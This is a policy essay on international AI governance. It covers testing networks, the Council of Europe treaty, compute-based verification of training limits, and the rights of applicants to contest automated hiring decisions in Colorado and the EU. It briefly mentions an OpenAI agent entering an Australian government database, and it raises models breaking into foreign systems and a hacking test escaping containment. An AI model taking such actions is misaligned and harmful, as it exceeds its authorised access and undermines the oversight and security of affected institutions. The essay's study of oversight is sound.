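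The network's American member hasn't always taken part. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't list the United States among the participants in the third exercise, which covered AI agents. NIST (2026), the U.S. standards agency that houses the American member, says it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Testers can still agree on how to measure a model when their governments disagree about what to do with the results.

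The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, writes voluntary technical standards. Its main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. An auditor can certify that Pellworth follows it, but the certificate covers Pellworth's procedures and doesn't show that its scores are fair. The OECD, a club of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the EU's AI Act defines an AI system much as the OECD does. The OECD has also published the due diligence guidance for companies, but neither it nor ISO can punish anybody.

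The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty among these instruments. Its Framework Convention requires governments to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also includes duties on remedies and risk management. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June. The United States signed in 2024 but hasn't ratified, so it has no duty to carry out the treaty.

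The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May 2026. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including three Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, and its countries take part through it, so the three member states will probably have to come from outside the EU, such as Norway or the United Kingdom. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gives no date on which the treaty starts to bind the EU.

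Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier models. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet made available, and it has no court or inspectors. Governments can also choose whether to apply its duties to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures".

| Function | Body or instrument | Who takes part | Power over developers | Results by late 2026 |
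|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN Panel | 40 experts | None | A preliminary report and several briefs |
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | None | Two full editions |
| Shared testing | Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | None | Three joint exercises and a testing guide |
| Standards | ISO | National standards bodies | None | ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards |
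| Standards | OECD | 38 countries | None | AI principles and company guidance |
| Binding commitments | Framework Convention | 21 signatories by June | Only through national law | EU ratification |

The UN also holds a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments talk but don't legislate. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

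### Proposals for something stronger

Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China did not join. At the UN Security Council that week, Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. In November the UN Secretary-General asked countries to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*).

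The companies made proposals at the same Security Council meeting, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast ways to report incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with evaluations that would let countries verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted to require companies to share full records of what their agents did. Of these proposals, his would have helped Hugging Face the most in July, although attackers can also learn from such records.

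Amodei's example shows why verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned countries from developing these weapons since 1975, whatever technology they use. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Another ban would add little without a way to catch violators.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The case is strongest for very large training runs, because they need a lot of chips and electricity.

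An NVIDIA H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million days on one chip, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Newer chips would do the same work with less hardware.

A run of 10^25 operations would need only 2,900 of these chips and 4 megawatts of power, and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Satellite images and electricity records might therefore help detect breaches of a high limit, but would be much less useful for a low one.

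For closer checks, each country could declare its advanced chips, and inspectors could compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would have to show which declared training run produced each snapshot, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to check the developer's account.

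Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 100 chips at random, the chance of picking at least one from that run is 1 − 0.971^100, or about 95%. This assumes that nobody can forge the snapshots and that the run uses declared chips. Hidden chips are a harder problem because a sample of declared chips can't include them.

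Better algorithms would gradually weaken the scheme, as they would any compute threshold. The agreed limit would have to fall, and breaches of a lower limit are easier to hide. An agreement could still give safety research several more years, which may be very valuable.

### Why an agreement might fail

Rivalry between the United States and China is the obvious obstacle to international agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in February that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He repeated this at the Security Council in September.

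But in the same week the two countries agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American government evidently objects to global institutions more than to deals with its main rival. The channel will need a definition of an "incident", which even the EU has struggled to write, because without one each side can decide that its own embarrassing accidents don't count.

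In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends would satisfy the wording of the agreement, just as a recruiter can satisfy a weak rule on human review. A foreign inspector would have almost no way to distinguish this automatic approval from genuine review.

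Inspections also put secrets at risk, because inspectors in a data centre might steal a model's weights or learn a valuable training method. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it might expose company and defence secrets. An agreement should start with checks on chips, sales records and electricity use, which would reveal less than reading a model's weights.

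Many people want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, said in an interview that one is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). His argument is convincing for models that anyone can download, but less so for advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

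The nuclear agency can't punish violators either. It can report a country to the Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, left the main nuclear treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The realistic penalty for breaking an AI agreement is that the other side stops complying too. That might deter the United States or China, which both have something to lose from a faster race, but it wouldn't deter a small country hosting one reckless lab.

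A small group could also write rules that everyone else has to accept. A deal between the United States, China and the main chip suppliers might be enough to start limiting training, and waiting for 190 countries to agree could delay a limit indefinitely. But countries outside the deal would bear the risk if the limit were too loose. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board includes countries without nuclear weapons, and an AI agency could do something similar.

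### What treaties already require of hiring and lending rules

Human rights treaties already require governments to protect people from discrimination, including by private employers. The Netherlands has ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which obliges it to act against hiring practices that disadvantage women. These might include penalizing applicants for career gaps. The United States has signed this convention but never ratified it. It has ratified the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, but on terms that generally prevent people from suing under it in American courts.

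These treaties can have real force where national courts apply them. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible welfare fraud. The judges found that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked.

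Trade law mostly limits how a country can write its rules. If a country has opened a service to foreign companies under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, it generally has to treat them no worse than its own. The Netherlands could require bias tests for all hiring software, but a rule that covered only American products would be hard to defend. For goods, governments must normally base technical rules on relevant international standards, so a voluntary ISO standard can gain some legal weight.

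Newer trade agreements also protect source code. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding it as a condition of sale, but lets regulators and courts demand it for a specific investigation. If Pellworth is American, Mexico can't routinely collect its code, but a Mexican regulator can ask for it when investigating a complaint.

None of this sets the number of days Harrow has to explain a rejection in Colorado, and a treaty probably shouldn't, because such rules have to fit local employment law. Any treaty that every country could accept would be too vague to help Boyle, because one detailed enough to help her would have to rewrite much of that law.

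### Countries that only use the models

Most countries have no frontier developer, and their markets are too small to make a foreign one change its product. They can still regulate their own institutions. Suppose a bank in Nairobi uses Quillon's model to decide on loans. Kenya's 2019 data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions, and a Kenyan regulator can question the bank without Quillon's permission.

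Kenya has much less control over the model. When the Commerce Department's order in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for 18 days, users everywhere lost access, and their governments had no right to a hearing. A bank that can't lend without one American model is seriously exposed to such a shutdown, so a regulator should require it to keep a substitute ready.

The two leading AI powers both offer other countries help. At a summit in Delhi in February, the United States urged them to achieve "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to create a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Countries that rely on either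 power's technology may become exposed to its foreign policy. Models that anyone can download reduce this risk, because nobody can switch off a copy, but running them well takes chips and engineers. The UN panel warned that AI's benefits won't be shared fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026).

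Buying together would help a little. A government that spends $5 million a year with Quillon has almost no influence on a company with sales of $20 billion. Twenty such governments would account for 0.5% of its sales, which might at least get them tests in their own languages and notice before the model changes. Kenya has already taken part in a joint exercise on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, described in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

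Some of these countries could also do work that the two powers can't do for themselves. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia help verify AI commitments. Chinese and American officials would hardly trust each other's inspectors in their data centres. They might accept inspectors from a third country more easily, though China probably wouldn't accept those from a close American ally like Australia unless they worked alongside inspectors from other countries.

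The next UN dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Countries without AI developers could use it to ask governments for a modest commitment to tell another country within three days of learning that a model has broken into its systems. This would require no inspectors or limits on research, and Australia could explain why it matters.

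## Giving affected people ways to contest decisions and influence rules

Someone who wants to contest a decision that an institution made with AI needs to do five things:

1. find out that the institution used AI
2. learn the main reasons for the result
3. correct any wrong data
4. reach a person who can change the result
5. if that fails, go to an outside body that can order a remedy

The order of these steps matters because Teresa Boyle can't dispute a score she has never heard of. Colorado and the EU both help her with some of them, but each stops helping at a different step.

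### Boyle's complaint in Colorado

Suppose Harrow Freight rejects Boyle in Denver in February 2027, after SB 26-189 takes effect. Harrow will have told her on the application page that it uses automated screening, and it must explain the decision, and the software's part in it, within 30 days. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill, as the Senate amended it in May, she can then ask for the product's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of data it used.

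She still may not learn why she scored 58, because the text doesn't expressly require Harrow to name the factors that lowered her score. Harrow can also withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. The October draft of the state's rules would at least have let her see the score itself. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to work out a company's model. Someone with thousands of scores might be able to do that, but Boyle would have only her own.

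The right to correct data covers factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software had recorded her four-year career gap as six years, she could have that fixed. But the gap is real, and the right doesn't cover her complaint that it shouldn't count against a dispatcher.

Human review is more promising, because the reviewer must read her application and must not default to the software's output. But Harrow can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable, and it may have hired someone else by the time its explanation reaches her.

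If Harrow ignores her, Boyle's only remaining option under this law is to complain to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that individuals can't sue a company for violating the law. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but a fine wouldn't get Boyle an interview. The Senate's version gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

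The department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and one missing explanation is unlikely to qualify. That policy may not last, since Colorado elected a new attorney general in November. For now, the court order in the xAI case prevents any enforcement. Boyle could still sue for discrimination under older laws, but such claims involve difficulties with proof and damages.

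California's rules would help her even less. They generally require a business to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a person who can overturn them. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for hiring tools that a business uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

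The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone. The 2023 SCHUFA ruling established that producing a credit score can count as such a decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the ruling left open how much the person may learn. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

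A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but it also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. A federal court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not given her a proper explanation. The agency told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already done enough.

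The EU judges held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, but the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see. Austria's law went too far because it generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

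If Boyle had applied in Rotterdam, Harrow could satisfy this standard by telling her that she would have scored 74 without the career gap, and that the fortieth applicant scored 71. Pellworth could find the 74 by removing the gap from a copy of her application and scoring it a few times. The judges also ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to give any explanation. But Punzi and colleagues warn that when developers like Quillon don't share enough information with system builders, this also harms the people being judged by the system. Pellworth can show that the gap mattered without being able to explain why Quillon's model penalises it.

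This route can also be slow. The ruling came more than five years after the woman in Vienna first won in court, and her case then had to go back to the Austrian court.

### Article 86 and the rest of the European path

The GDPR right is weakest when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of those cases. It applies when three conditions are met:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed areas, other than critical infrastructure
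- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way
- the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It sets no deadline for the explanation and gives nobody a right to a new decision.

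Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but it seems unworkable without the delayed rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027. Boyle probably can't count on it before then.

European correction rights are somewhat broader than Colorado's. Under the GDPR, Boyle can have incomplete data completed, including by adding her own statement. She could explain that she managed her father's care for four years, although Harrow wouldn't have to give the statement any weight.

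Because Harrow's software rejected her without anyone reading her application, she should also be able to reach a person. If Harrow relies on an exception for contracts or consent, it must let her ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. If no exception applies, the automated rejection was unlawful.

After that, she can go to the Dutch data protection authority or a court. The authority can order Harrow to give her the explanation or stop the processing, and a court can award compensation, but neither would normally make Harrow hire her.

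| Step | Colorado | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Find out about the AI | Notice before use | GDPR notice if software decides alone; AI Act notice from December 2027 |
| Learn the reasons | A description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days | How the software used her data, and later the main elements of the decision |
| Correct data | Factual errors | Factual errors and missing information |
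| Reach a person | If commercially reasonable | If software decided alone |
| Go to an outside body | The attorney general, who can decline to act | An authority or court |

### What one applicant can't see

All these rights cover only Boyle's own file, so none of them would show her that the software rejects women more often than men. Suppose 20,000 people apply to employers that use Pellworth's product. Applicants without a career gap have an 8% chance of reaching the shortlist, and applicants with one have a 2% chance. The software treats men and women with the same history identically, but many more women have gaps.

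| | Applicants | With a career gap | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,000 | 4,000 | 560 | 5.6% |
| Men | 10,000 | 500 | 770 | 7.7% |

Women's selection rate is 0.73 times men's, below the 0.8 that American lawyers treat as a warning sign. Boyle couldn't discover this by asking her friends, because the employers reject more than 92% of both groups. A perfect explanation of her score wouldn't reveal it either. Harrow could truthfully tell her that the gap lowered her score, and she still wouldn't know that the same rule had kept hundreds of other women off shortlists.

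Harrow might not notice either, because its own numbers are too small to rule out chance. Someone has to combine the results from many employers.

### Acting for many people at once

A group claim can do this, because a court can order companies to hand over records about everybody. In the Workday case, however, thousands of plaintiffs still received data that left out applicants' ages. European law lets nonprofits bring GDPR complaints on people's behalf. Consumer groups can also bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act, though a job applicant may not count as a consumer.

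Dutch law goes further by letting organisations sue to protect a general interest. Civil liberties groups used this right to challenge SyRI, the welfare-fraud system, before the court in The Hague, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case. They didn't have to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been difficult because the government had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data. The judges ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life. They also saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, but they couldn't check whether the risk had materialised.

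The government didn't appeal. In Rotterdam, residents and the union had already persuaded the mayor to end a local SyRI project in 2019. But parliament passed another law in 2024 that lets agencies combine data, and opponents nicknamed it "Super SyRI".

Audits can find problems that individual complaints miss. Rotterdam used its own model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. The city's audit office criticised it in 2021, and the city suspended it that year. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* later obtained the model and its training data, and found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch. The people it scored could not have discovered this pattern from their own letters.

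The AI Act lets equality bodies and other rights authorities access documents about high-risk systems and ask for technical tests if the documents aren't enough. Colorado's law has no similar system of routine audits. Its attorney general can investigate, but employers don't have to report selection rates to anyone.

Researchers have even less access. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but the AI Act gives them no equivalent right for hiring software. They can still test employers from outside. In one American study, economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, which contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often. The difference was much larger at some companies than at others. This method can reveal discrimination but not whether a recruiter or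 software caused it, so access to the scores would still be useful.

### How often people use their rights

There are no EU-wide figures on how many people ask for an explanation of an automated decision or how often the answer changes anything. Colorado's rights and Article 86 are too new to have a record. In New York City, state auditors found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools.

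The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2023 private insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage plans, which mainly cover people over 65. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

These numbers cover all refusals, whether or not the insurer used AI, and people probably appeal when they have a strong case. But if only a quarter of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong, that would be about 700,000 mistakes, more than twice the roughly 300,000 refusals overturned on appeal. A right to appeal can therefore work well for the people who use it and still leave most mistakes uncorrected.

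Correction rights can also work if people get help. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with an expert's help. About one in five got at least one correction, and 13% saw their credit score change. But most people who dispute a report don't have an expert to help them, and the study dealt with factual errors, while Boyle's career gap is not a factual error.

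Group pressure can be much faster. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator awarded school grades using a statistical formula that lowered almost 40% of the grades teachers had recommended. Everyone got their results on the same day, so students could compare them and see that the formula favoured small classes, which are more common in private schools. They protested, and the government abandoned the formula within four days. Rejected job applicants can't organise like this because they don't know who the others are.

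### Influence over frontier developers

Boyle can ask for a review because Harrow made a decision about her. Quillon's decision to train a larger model isn't about any particular person, so nobody has anything to appeal. The public can only try to influence the developer's choices or the law.

Public consultation is the most common way to influence a law, and Colorado's rulemaking on automated decisions is a well-documented example. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, anyone could comment before the department drafted the rules and again after it published the draft. The October draft adopted the Chamber of Commerce's preferred standard for material influence, and Crenshaw acknowledged that it included several changes in response to earlier comments. EPIC and two other consumer groups still thought deployers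 could use the draft to avoid responsibility.

Consultation can change a rule, but it favours organisations that employ people to monitor the process. For example, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis of Colorado's draft, but only within five days of its publication, and few rejected job applicants read the state register closely enough to meet that deadline. On frontier development, the sponsors of the federal bill narrowed its preemption clause after seven weeks of comments. This shows that comments affected a proposal, but not yet a law or a developer.

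Organisers of citizens' assemblies try to reach people who would never send a comment. They choose members by lottery, give them time to hear from experts, and ask them for recommendations. No assembly has had a documented effect on a law about frontier AI. The closest example of public input affecting a developer is an online exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added a principle about disability rights to the ones it used for Claude.

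This effect was real but small. The participants influenced how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should train a more powerful model or how to contain its tests. The company also chose the question and could have ignored the answer. An assembly would have more influence if a government promised in advance to respond publicly to each recommendation, or asked the assembly about something still undecided, such as when to require approval before release.

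Workers have more direct influence because developers need them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the U.S. military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Employees can change a company's policy, but only while the company worries about losing them.

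They also know about dangers before anyone outside does. Suppose an engineer at Quillon discovers that a hacking test has a working internet connection, and the managers won't stop it. If no law forbids the test, the engineer may have no protection for warning the government. Bullock identified this flaw in June's draft of the Great American AI Act, which protected people who reported violations of federal law, and reports that Representative Trahan's office was open to fixing it. Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law.

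California's SB 53 already protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only when they come from employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found the problem by accident might not qualify. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. There is little public evidence yet of what these channels have achieved, and confidential reports will always be hard to study. Grassley's wider protection still makes sense, because a mistaken warning usually does little harm compared with a containment failure that nobody reports.

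Elections give the public the most power, but voters rarely choose a candidate because of AI. Elected officials can still influence AI rules between elections. EPIC notes that forty attorneys general and hundreds of legislators opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, though nobody can tell how many senators that opposition swayed. People in other countries, such as the Australians whose government database an OpenAI agent entered, cannot vote in U.S. elections.

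### Who has to do the work

Critics argue that individual rights shift the work of governance onto the people with the least power. Suppose Boyle applies for 80 jobs and spends two hours on each rejection, reading the explanation, requesting her data and asking for a review. That is 160 hours of unpaid work, or about a month full-time. Harrow could find the same problem for everyone by testing 50 edited applications, which would take about a day.

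People with time, money and confidence are also more likely to appeal, so an institution that corrects only contested decisions may treat everyone else worse by comparison. In the Delphi study, experts considered affected people highly vulnerable to AI risks but assigned them little responsibility for addressing those risks. A law that relies mostly on complaints instead places much of that responsibility on them.

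This is a convincing argument against substituting individual rights for testing and inspection, but a much weaker one against having the rights at all. Affected people sometimes know things that no inspector does, and their complaints can expose a problem that officials would rather ignore. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents and their lawyer challenged the tax authority for years, and their persistence helped journalists and members of parliament uncover the scandal. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families in 2017, but the government did not resign until 2021, which was far too long to rely on families who had lost their savings.

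Legislators can make these rights easier to use while keeping their benefits. Harrow could send Boyle her score and the main reasons for it with the rejection, without her having to ask. A union or nonprofit could complain for her without finding a lawyer or a named victim. Institutions could publish how many people asked for a review and how many decisions changed. The Senate's version of Colorado's bill requires the attorney general to report each year on enforcement actions, but not on either of these numbers.

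The most useful change would be to make one successful complaint trigger a review of similar cases. If a reviewer finds that the career gap shouldn't have lowered Boyle's score, Harrow should have to reconsider the other 59 applicants with career gaps, whether or not they complained.
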